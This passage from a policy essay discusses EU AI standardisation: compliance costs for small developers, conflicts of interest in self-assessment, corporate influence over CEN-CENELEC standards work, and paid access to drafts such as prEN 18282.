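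The cost of compliance falls hardest on small developers. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) claims that the ETSI standard lowers compliance costs for businesses, but gives no figures. A shared baseline could save money if it replaces a different questionnaire from every customer, but continuous auditing requires monitoring infrastructure, specialist staff and an AI training programme, which a company of five people may not be able to afford. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that the Omnibus simplifies documentation for small and mid-sized companies. This is the right place to save, because shorter forms don't help an attacker. Reducing the attack budget in the tests would help attackers, who don't go easier on a product because its maker is small. Small companies could also reuse the developer's test results for a model they haven't changed, and test only what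 they have added.

Self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether a product passes also profits from selling it. It is still reasonable for a product that can do little harm, since the company knows the product best, outside experts are scarce, and authorities can punish false declarations. Those reasons are less convincing for a system that screens thousands of job applicants, because outsiders have often broken defences that looked sound in their designers' own tests. The provider of such a system could be required to hire an independent tester for the attacks and still do the rest of the assessment itself.

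Interested parties also help write the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. The European Commission replied that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and that CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they include smaller companies and civil society. But when the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it held no documents showing them, so the public can't check whether the complaint is true.

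Drafts are also hard to obtain. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) notes in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. CEN-CENELEC emphasise that anyone could comment on prEN 18282 during its public enquiry, but people had to buy the draft to read it. The fee is small for a company that sells border-control software, but it deters a student who has found a flaw in one clause. Standards bodies depend partly on sales, so free access would require other funding. ETSI publishes its standards free of charge, and the Commission could pay CEN and CENELEC to do the same for drafts that support a law.
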